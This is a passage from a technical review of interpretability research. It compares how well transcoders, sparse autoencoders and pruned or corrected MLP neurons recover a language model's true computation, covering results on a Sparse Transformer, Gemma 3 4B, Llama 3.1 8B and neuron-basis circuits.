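The main transcoder, with K = 8, has an error below 1%, yet its similarity to the true input vectors is only 0.564. It could have copied the layer exactly, with an error of zero and a similarity of 1. Training produced a different solution that is nearly as accurate. The result was consistent across the three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0002 in the similarities.

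Among the five transcoders, lower error always goes with better recovery of the output vectors. The SAEs follow the same pattern, except that the Matryoshka SAE has a lower error than the K = 4 SAE but a slightly lower similarity. Reconstruction error would have been a useful guide for choosing between transcoders of this layer.

At low errors, however, reducing the error further raises the similarity only slightly. Going from the Matryoshka transcoder to the K = 4 transcoder lowers the error by about a third and raises the similarity of the output vectors by 0.10. Going from K = 4 to K = 16 divides the error by 3.5 but raises the similarity by only 0.06. Five settings on one layer are too few to establish a general rule, but they give no reason to expect that a slightly lower error would bring the similarity close to 1.

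### Equal error with different features

The relation between reconstruction error and similarity does not hold when transcoders are compared with SAEs. The Matryoshka transcoder has an error of 0.0361 and the TopK SAE with K = 8 has an error of 0.0358, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the transcoder's similarity to the true output vectors is 0.559, while the SAE's is 0.464. The gap in similarity is larger between the K = 4 transcoder and the K = 16 SAE, which have errors of 0.0237 and 0.0247 but similarities of 0.661 and 0.469, even though the SAE can use four times as many features on each token.

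Korznikov and colleagues find this surprising because the SAE seems to have the easier task. The output it receives is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set, and the SAE has enough features to represent every vector in the set. They suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with features that describe the outputs conveniently but play no part in producing them. A transcoder is less able to do this because it has to predict the output from the MLP's input.

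They also argue that the transcoder doesn't outperform the SAE merely because it has the same form as the MLP. With K = 4, K = 16, BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, the form is no longer identical, and the transcoder's similarity is still at least 1.5 times the SAE's. This answers only part of the objection, because in all these settings the transcoder still reads the MLP's input through one matrix and keeps the strongest responses, as the Sparse Transformer does to choose its neurons. An SAE has to identify which eight neurons fired from the sum of their outputs, and one matrix followed by TopK may be unable to do that reliably when 8,192 output vectors share 256 dimensions. Transcoders might have less of an advantage in an ordinary MLP, whose neurons may be mixtures of many concepts.

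### Does a partial match mean a different computation?

Very different transcoders could have an average of 0.709. Every output vector might have a match of about 0.71, as it would if each learned feature were an equal mixture of two perpendicular neurons. Or the transcoder might have learned 62% of the neurons perfectly and matched the other 38% only at the chance level of 0.24, which also gives an average of about 0.71 (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.24). Telling these cases apart would require the individual similarities.

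Rare neurons could explain part of the shortfall. Reconstruction error weights each neuron by how often and how strongly it fires, whereas MMCS counts all neurons equally. Eight of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active on each token, so the average neuron fires on about 0.1% of tokens. One neuron in the last layer fires on only 0.01%, so a transcoder that missed a neuron like it would lose very little accuracy.

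But rare neurons could explain all of it only if they fired extremely rarely. If 38% of the neurons were missing and their contributions were lost, they could supply at most about 1% of the squared output, because otherwise the error would be higher than it is. If all neurons are equally strong when they fire, the missing ones would have to fire about 40 times less often than the average neuron. It seems more likely that the transcoder also represents some common neurons imperfectly.

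Dead neurons have a smaller effect on the average. About 3.5% of the model's neurons fire on fewer than one token in a million, so a transcoder has almost no chance to learn them. If the middle layer has the same share of dead neurons and the transcoder matches them only by chance, leaving them out would raise the average from 0.709 to about 0.73.

A low similarity between input vectors can also be harmless. Suppose the third coordinate of the input is always zero in real text. A neuron with the input vector (1, 0, 0) and a feature with the input vector (1, 0, 1) then have the same activation on every token, although their cosine is only 0.71. The difference would matter only if someone changed the third coordinate, for example by steering the model. An error in an output vector, however, changes the output directly unless another feature cancels it. This may be why the transcoders match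 the output vectors better than the input vectors in every setting.

Merged features are a more serious problem for circuit tracing. If two neurons nearly always fire together, a transcoder can replace them with one feature that writes the sum of their output vectors. This would hardly change the reconstruction error, but the graph would show the two neurons as a single cause, and a researcher who switched off that feature would remove the effects of both.

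A high MMCS wouldn't prove that the computation is the same, either. Korznikov and colleagues match input and output vectors separately, so a transcoder that had learned all the right vectors but connected each input vector to the wrong output vector would score 1 on both. Its reconstruction error would be very large, so the two measures together are more informative than either alone. Comparing which neurons and features fire on each token would be a more direct test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this for SAEs on artificial data, and the Sparse Transformer would allow the same test on real text.

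### A dense student of the same layer

Korznikov and colleagues also replaced the middle layer's MLP with a dense MLP that is less readable than the original. It has 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many can fire, and they trained it using only the squared error between its output and the original's. This *student* reached an NMSE of 0.078, which they call a faithful approximation. That is about eight times the main transcoder's error and twice the main SAE's.

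The Sparse Transformer measures how the student represents each original neuron by averaging every student neuron's activation over the tokens on which the original neuron fires. It scales these averages to sum to 1, so each student neuron has a share of the total, or mass. About 20 student neurons account for 80% of the mass for a given original neuron. In the other direction, each student neuron draws 80% of its mass from about 150 original neurons.

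One student neuron combines four original neurons with unrelated roles. They fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promote body parts, verbs, the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The student's weights also reflect such mixtures. When the researchers averaged the original neurons' vectors, weighted by each neuron's share in a student neuron, the result had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the student neuron's vector, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

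Most of the difference between 20 and 150, which they interpret as the expected sign of superposition, follows from the widths alone. Twenty out of 1,024 student neurons is 2.0%, and 150 out of 8,192 original neurons is 1.8%, so the mass is about equally concentrated in both directions. Better evidence for superposition is that the mass is much more concentrated than in their random baseline, and that the weights line up. The shares measure only which neurons are active together, so they don't show that each student neuron performs 150 separate computations.

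The student reproduces most of the output with neurons that don't match the original's one to one. If ordinary MLPs compress a sparser computation in this way, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a transcoder must do the reverse and recover many sparse units from a few mixed neurons. The main experiment on the Sparse Transformer doesn't test this, because that model's MLP is already sparse.

### Explained variance and recovered features

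*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a wider team, tested SAEs on artificial data. The data were vectors in 100 dimensions, each a sum of known features. About 20 of the 3,200 features were active at a time, and each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. This test has more active features per dimension than the Sparse Transformer, where eight neurons are active in 256 dimensions.

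When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. All four are SAEs with the same input and target, so the difference in recovery can't come from comparing two kinds of replacement. This difference also shows that the orderly relation among the five transcoders doesn't hold in general.

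The features that the SAEs missed were mostly rare, so missing them added little to the reconstruction error. Firing probabilities across all the features ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all activations. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance without finding the other nine tenths.

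By the same calculation, the most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of activations. If TopK found roughly those, its missing features can't explain why it failed to reconstruct 29% of the variance. It had probably learned most of the vectors it needed but often failed to select the right 20. The other designs lacked many of the vectors. Two SAEs can therefore have the same error for different reasons.

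Three of the designs failed even when all features were equally common, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. They explained about 67% of the variance, and BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. TopK found 99.9%. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a more general feature is present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features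 into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance and recovered the features less well.

Matryoshka training did worst among the Sparse Transformer's transcoders on both reconstruction error and recovery. The SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* had only 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, and many of the true features were arranged from general to specific, which suits Matryoshka training because it learns general patterns first. The transcoders had one feature for every neuron. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also ran their SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and found Matryoshka the worst at recovery there too. Their similarity measure and training settings differed from those in *SynthSAEBench*, so it is unclear which design is best. Explained variance is a poor guide to recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* results, but in Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues'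 results on the same data, the two measures rank the four designs almost identically.

### Random features with low error

When the true features are unknown, an SAE's reconstruction error can still be compared with that of an SAE whose features are random or kept close to random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B with 160 active features per token. A normal BatchTopK SAE explained 85% of the variance. When they fixed all the decoder vectors at random values and trained only the other parameters, the SAE explained 57%. It explained 79% when each decoder vector could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

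The SAE with the restricted decoder also did about as well as the normal one on other tests. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal SAE. On a test of whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, it scored 0.73 against 0.72. With completely fixed decoder vectors, that score fell to 0.55.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The result with fixed decoders supports this for explained variance, since random directions account for more than half of it. The result with restricted decoders is weaker evidence than it looks, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that value (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The main SAE averaged only 0.464 on the Sparse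 Transformer, so the restricted SAE could still learn a good deal. With a limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a feature, explained variance fell to 69% and the score for changing facts fell to 0.68.

They did not run this test on transcoders, and they don't claim that the same gaps would appear there. A transcoder of the Sparse Transformer with fixed random output vectors would be a useful comparison. The similarity between its output vectors and the true ones would be about 0.24, and its error would show how accurate a transcoder can be without finding the true vectors.

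## Gemma 3: transcoders compared with the model's own neurons

Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer to have sparse, readable neurons, so those neurons were what a transcoder should recover. Researchers train transcoders on ordinary models because they believe that the neurons in those models are neither sparse nor readable. Shabalin and Piotrowski question this belief. They compare 13 open transcoders, for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, with a much simpler replacement: the original MLP with all but its most active neurons switched off. Most of their detailed results are for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

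### One neuron, two detectors

In a gated MLP, the activation of neuron *i* is a product of two numbers:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\, x, \qquad u_i = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\, x$$

The function σ returns almost zero when g_i is clearly negative and almost g_i itself when g_i is large. A strong activation therefore nearly always needs a positive g_i, but u_i can have either sign. Suppose a neuron has the gate vector (1, 0) and the up vector (0, 1):

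| Input | *g* | *u* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | about 9 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | about −9 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | about 0 |

The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when the input points along (1, 1) and subtracts it when the input points along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the two kinds of input may have nothing in common. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that real neurons behave much like this one. Their gate and up vectors are roughly perpendicular, and strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common.

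The comparison therefore counts each neuron as two units, one for each sign, with input directions W_gate + W_up and W_gate − W_up. This gives Gemma 3 4B 20,480 units per layer. Some neurons that look polysemantic may have just two meanings, one for each sign.

### Pruning and correcting the MLP

The pruned replacement computes all the neuron activations on a token, keeps the *k* largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero, which gives the layer an L0 of *k* without any training. The paper uses *k* = 32, 64 and 128. A fixed threshold would work less well than a fixed *k*, because activations in Qwen 3, another family of open models, grow about tenfold from the early to the late layers.

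Thousands of weak neurons can add up to a substantial part of the output, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also train corrections. If *y* is the pruned output and *x* the layer's input, the first two versions are

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\, y + b$$

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\, y + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b$$

A third version also learns a small extra term for each neuron and sign. The first correction amounts to replacing each neuron's output vector *v* with W_recon *v*, while the neuron still detects exactly what it did before. For Gemma 3 4B, W_recon has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion in Google's transcoder for the same layer.

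With the first correction, the pruned neurons have a higher FVU than the transcoders but a substantially lower KL divergence from the original model. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore favor the transcoders, even though their predictions match the original model's less closely. Adding the skip matrix brings the neurons' FVU below the transcoders' but does not lower the KL further. So the skip matrix reconstructs a part of the output that makes little difference to the predictions.

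The earlier calculation about sensitive directions suggests a possible reason. The pruned layer's error is the sum of thousands of small contributions, so it may resemble random noise and fall mostly in directions that hardly affect the prediction. A transcoder's error may be more systematic. Nobody has tested this explanation on these replacements.

### Is the comparison fair?

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections on a loss that combines each layer's FVU with the KL divergence from the original model, scaled so that the two terms have similar weight. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives squared error as the reconstruction loss for its transcoders. The neurons therefore outperform the transcoders on a measure that the neurons' corrections were trained to improve. The corrections were also trained on FineWeb, the same web text collection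 that supplied the test data.

Training several layers on a shared KL loss can also make them compensate for each other's errors, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with end-to-end transcoders. The FVU term limits this but may not prevent it. A fairer comparison would apply the same trained correction to the transcoders' outputs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski write that transcoders have a higher KL than "any neuron variant". Read literally, this includes the uncorrected neurons, which had no training on KL or anything else, so it would answer much of the objection. But on Gemma 3 4B the uncorrected neurons have an FVU above 1, so only the corrected versions matter there. The correction may also explain why Ameisen and colleagues found the opposite on 18L, where a CLT matched the original model's top prediction more often than neurons with weak activations set to zero did.

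Better evidence comes from transcoders that differ only in how they relate to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary TopK transcoder and three variants. In the first variant, the encoder vectors start at the neurons' input directions. In the second, each feature belongs to one neuron and can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. The third has an extra loss term that rewards features for resembling a combination of four neurons. The last column of the table gives the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's:

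| Transcoder of Gemma 3 4B | FVU | KL | Jacobian cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, K = 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |
| Ordinary, K = 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Encoders start at neurons, K = 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Features tied to neurons, K = 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Rewarded for resembling neurons, K = 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Google's, L0 of 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 | 0.202 |
| Google's, L0 of 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 | 0.296 |

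The FVU and the cosine are for layer 22. The KL values probably come from replacing all 34 MLPs, because they are too large to come from replacing one and the paper mentions five transcoders trained on every layer.

Among the four transcoders with K = 32, the ordinary one has the lowest FVU, but two others have a lower KL. Their training as described includes no KL loss, so KL training can't explain why the two measures rank them differently. The differences are small, however, and the variant with the extra loss term does worse than the ordinary transcoder on both measures. Allowing more active features improves both measures. For Google's transcoders, raising the L0 from 47 to 154 lowers the FVU by about a third and the KL by nearly three quarters.

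The FVUs in the first five rows can't be compared with those in the last two, because Google's transcoders predict the output after Gemma 3's extra normalisation step and the others predict a different target. The KL values are more comparable, but they favour the first five rows, whose training text comes from the same collection as the test text.

### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski define a *neuron feature* as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron. The cosine similarity threshold is usually 0.7 and sometimes 0.6. Such a match wouldn't happen by chance, because by a rough calculation, the closest of 20,480 random directions in 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given vector.

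In Google's sparser transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 22% of the active features in the first half of the model and 53% in the second half. They are only 7% of all features in the second half, but they fire much more often than the others. The pattern varies between models. In one transcoder for Qwen 3, neuron features fall from 26% of the active features in the first half to 14% in the second. Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs built from the Gemma transcoder, especially near the output. After pruning to the most influential features, they account for 13% to 25% of the features in the first third of the model and 56% to 61% in the last third.

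A transcoder feature can write almost the same vector as a neuron but fire on different tokens, so both the encoder and decoder vectors need to match. Shabalin and Piotrowski took feature-neuron pairs with matching decoders, whether or not their encoders matched, and measured how well the neuron's activation predicts when the feature fires. Their metric was the AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The median was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7. The median was about 0.998 for pairs with encoder similarity above 0.85, but only about 0.61 for pairs with encoder similarity between 0.3 and 0.5.

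### A copy of the MLP that fails to copy its neurons

Even a replacement with the same form as the original MLP doesn't recover all of its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs to minimize squared error against the output of the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. One had 10,240 neurons, as many as the original, so it could have copied the layer perfectly. The narrowest had an eighth as many.

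| Neurons in the copy | Original neurons matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

From the widest copy to the narrowest, the FVU rose about sevenfold, from 0.023 to 0.152, while the share of matched neurons fell about 80-fold. The narrowest copy still explained 85% of the variance, but it matched fewer than 1% of the original's neurons. It had one neuron for every eight in the original, so it could have matched up to 12.5%.

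For example, neuron 4300 in the original fires on opening brackets in asides and writes a particular vector. In the copy with 2,560 neurons, the neuron that detects opening brackets pushes the output in the wrong direction along that vector. Neurons for other punctuation correct this, including one for em dashes that is strong enough to do so alone. A researcher who traced the copy would find em dashes involved in a step that the original performs with a bracket detector.

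### Jacobian agreement in real transcoders

The absolute-value network showed why a low error on the data can hide wrong slopes. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the slopes of Google's transcoders, using the same cosine between Jacobians as Lindsey and colleagues. They also computed the cosine for subsets of the active features:

| Active features included | Cosine with the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
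| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All others | about 0.05 |

Google's less sparse transcoder explains 89% of the variance of the output at layer 22 but only about 9% of how the output responds to small changes in the input. The 9% is the square of 0.3, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's. If a matrix has cosine *c* with a target, the best multiple of it accounts for a share *c*² of the target's squared length.

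Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its L0. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian in descending order, the highest cosine that any matrix of rank L0 can reach is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le L_0} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

If all 2,560 singular values were equal, the limit at an L0 of 47 would be √(47/2560), or about 0.14. Google's sparser transcoder reaches 0.20, so the singular values must be unequal and the actual limit must be higher.

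With the same number of active units, the pruned MLP has a cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski report that it gets most of the way to the limit. The pruned MLP has an advantage because each neuron it keeps contributes an exactly correct term. But the limit doesn't depend on using neurons, so the transcoders' distance from it is a real shortfall.

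The table also needs some care. Equal cosines for all features and for neuron features alone don't strictly show that the others contribute nothing, because a cosine ignores length. Suppose the two groups' Jacobians are perpendicular and the second is a third as long as the first. The combined cosine is then

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.33}{\sqrt{1 + 0.33^2}} \approx 0.30$$

The second group adds a little that is correct, but it also adds length in irrelevant directions, and the two effects cancel.

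Olah's doubt about perfect Jacobian matching also applies here, since side effects of superposition lower even a good transcoder's cosine. But in Olah's example, the feature that the model really uses has the largest singular value and therefore a high cosine. If the non-neuron features were recovering such features, their cosines should be much higher than 0.05. Either they aren't recovering them, or the side effects in this layer are much larger than in the example.

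All these measurements concern very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test whether the transcoders and the MLP respond alike to interventions. A feature can have the right slope on a token and still switch off after a moderate change, as the hidden corrections in the absolute-value network did. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests cover larger changes, but no one appears to have run them separately for neuron features and the rest.

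### Training seeds and starting points

A feature that reflects something in the MLP should reappear when training starts from different random values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 with K = 64 and counted a feature as stable if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other run. With about 262,000 features, 21,000 were stable and 14,000 were neuron features. Making the transcoder four times as wide, with a million features, raised the number of stable features only to 22,000, which is close to the number of neurons counted by sign.

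The features that weren't neuron features also changed less during training. In a TopK transcoder, the typical neuron feature ended up almost perpendicular to its random starting encoder, while the other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, and many stayed above 0.8.

These two findings are not fully independent, because randomness left over from initialization can affect both. Random starting vectors in two runs are nearly perpendicular, so if a feature's encoder keeps a cosine of *c* with its starting vector in both runs, the two encoders can have a cosine of at most 1 − *c*² with each other, even if everything they learned is identical. At *c* = 0.8 that is 0.36, far below the threshold for stability. The leftover randomness can also hide a neuron feature, because it limits how closely the encoder can match a neuron, as it did for the SAEs with restricted decoders. Shabalin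 and Piotrowski acknowledge that this makes their definition less robust. Some unstable features may therefore be unfinished versions of stable ones.

Starting the encoders at neuron directions raised the share of features whose encoder resembles a neuron (a cosine above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. But training largely preserves an encoder's starting direction, so the increase is weak evidence that neurons are the right units. When Shabalin and Piotrowski required both the encoder and decoder vectors to match a neuron's at a cosine threshold of 0.6, only about 30% of features qualified as neuron features.

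JumpReLU transcoders do not fit the same explanation. At the same width, 67,000 features were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 reproducible features matched no single neuron. Most features still in use had also moved far from their starting points. The abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong for JumpReLU transcoders. Most of the 13 open transcoders use JumpReLU, including all of Google's. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave the explanation of these stable features to future work.

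### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part and found 87 in a public transcoder with 131,000 features. They divided these into 63 whose decoders closely match one of the neurons and 24 that match less well, then subtracted their contributions from the MLP's output in the original model:

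| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Removing the 24 less aligned features alone had no noticeable effect, but removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the 24 are artifacts of incomplete training, but these features evidently matter once the closely matched ones are gone, perhaps because they write part of the same information.

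The experiment shows that the features write in directions the model needs for addition, which is unsurprising because the researchers selected them on that basis. It is weaker evidence that the features detect the right inputs. The 63 features' responses to pairs of numbers are better evidence of this, because they resemble those of the matched neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78.

### Cross-layer features

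Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature they computed the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

$$\frac{\sum_{L' > L} \lVert w^{L \to L'} \rVert^2}{\sum_{L' \ge L} \lVert w^{L \to L'} \rVert^2}$$

Here *w* is the decoder vector from the feature's own layer *L* to layer *L′*. If a feature's decoder vectors have length 1 to its own layer and 2 to the next, the later-layer share of its squared decoder length is 4/5. This share correlated negatively with the similarity between the feature's encoder and the closest neuron's, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. Features unlike any neuron typically had more than 80% of their squared decoder length in vectors to later layers.

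The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which would fit the shortcut that Lange and colleagues found. But cross-layer superposition could produce the same correlation.

### What transcoders find and neurons miss

The clearest advantage of transcoders is in recognising word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and looked for the single unit in the first six layers that best separates the pair from texts with only one of the two words. In layer 0 of Gemma 3 4B, a single transcoder feature reached an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.891 for a single neuron. With eight units, the figures were 0.996 and 0.991, so nearly the same information is present in the neurons but is spread over several of them.

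The difference is larger in the texts that activate the chosen unit most. For Google's transcoder, the top text contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for neurons. This percentage also depends on the transcoder's design. On Qwen 3 4B, it was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for a plain TopK one, although both separated the pairs about equally well.

The result was reversed on 113 broader classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming code, where neurons did better than features. The best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B reached an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.849 for the best feature. The neuron scored higher on 70 tasks, the feature scored higher on 18, and the rest were ties. A unit can do well on such a task by responding to something correlated with the category, so these scores don't show that the neuron represents the category.

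Transcoders can also combine neurons into clearer units. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in layer 22 are active, but none is specific to the colour. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general and a third to words that sound like "red". A TopK transcoder has features that fire only on "red", and their decoders are approximately weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors. One of these decoders has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the closest single neuron and 0.78 with a combination of four. It is uncertain whether the model uses this combination as a unit or whether it is only convenient for the transcoder.

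Learned features have scored higher than neurons on broader ratings of interpretability, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) rated transcoder features above SAE features in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. The neurons' good results in the newer work concern only their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they explain the earlier gap but do not close it.

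In attribution graphs, Google's transcoders have higher replacement scores than pruned neurons at the L0 levels researchers would use. If one feature replaces several neurons, a graph with the same number of units can account for more of the influence on the answer. A high replacement score does not prove mechanistic faithfulness, but it is an advantage for researchers who need a small, readable graph.

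All 13 transcoders imitate MLPs from dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP in a given layer. Many newer models instead send each token through a few MLPs chosen from a larger set of smaller ones, and the paper has only preliminary results for these models.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit made of neurons has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are parts of the original model. The usual objection is that such circuits would be too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", where the next verb should be "are" and not "is".

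They rank neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits and keep the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. To check the result, they run the original model with every other neuron set to its average activation. Their score, called faithfulness, has the same form as loss recovered, with the logit difference in place of the loss. It is 1 for the full model and 0 when every neuron is set to its average. A second test, called completeness, sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should bring the score close to 0.

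About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, roughly the same number as with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, they often used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the activations inside the MLP, and Arora and colleagues found that this makes circuits about 100 times larger. Second, the standard method for estimating effects was noisy. Their alternative, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the given text and needs only one backward pass.

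RelP halves the slopes through the product in a gated neuron, because the contributions would otherwise add up to twice the activation. For example, if a neuron multiplies 3 by 3, its activation is 9, but multiplying each factor by its slope and adding the results gives 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 18.

Arora and colleagues also tested a question that Anthropic had studied with CLTs, about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked 23 by hand, which fell into six groups with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. For most of the 50 such questions they tested, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

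This makes neurons a serious baseline, but it doesn't show they are better than transcoders. The direct comparison was with SAEs, on one grammatical skill, and the Dallas study has no matching scores for a CLT. Faithfulness here is also behavioural, because it measures one logit difference and not the steps that lead to it. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group them. Transcoders that merge related neurons might help, if the model uses those neurons together.
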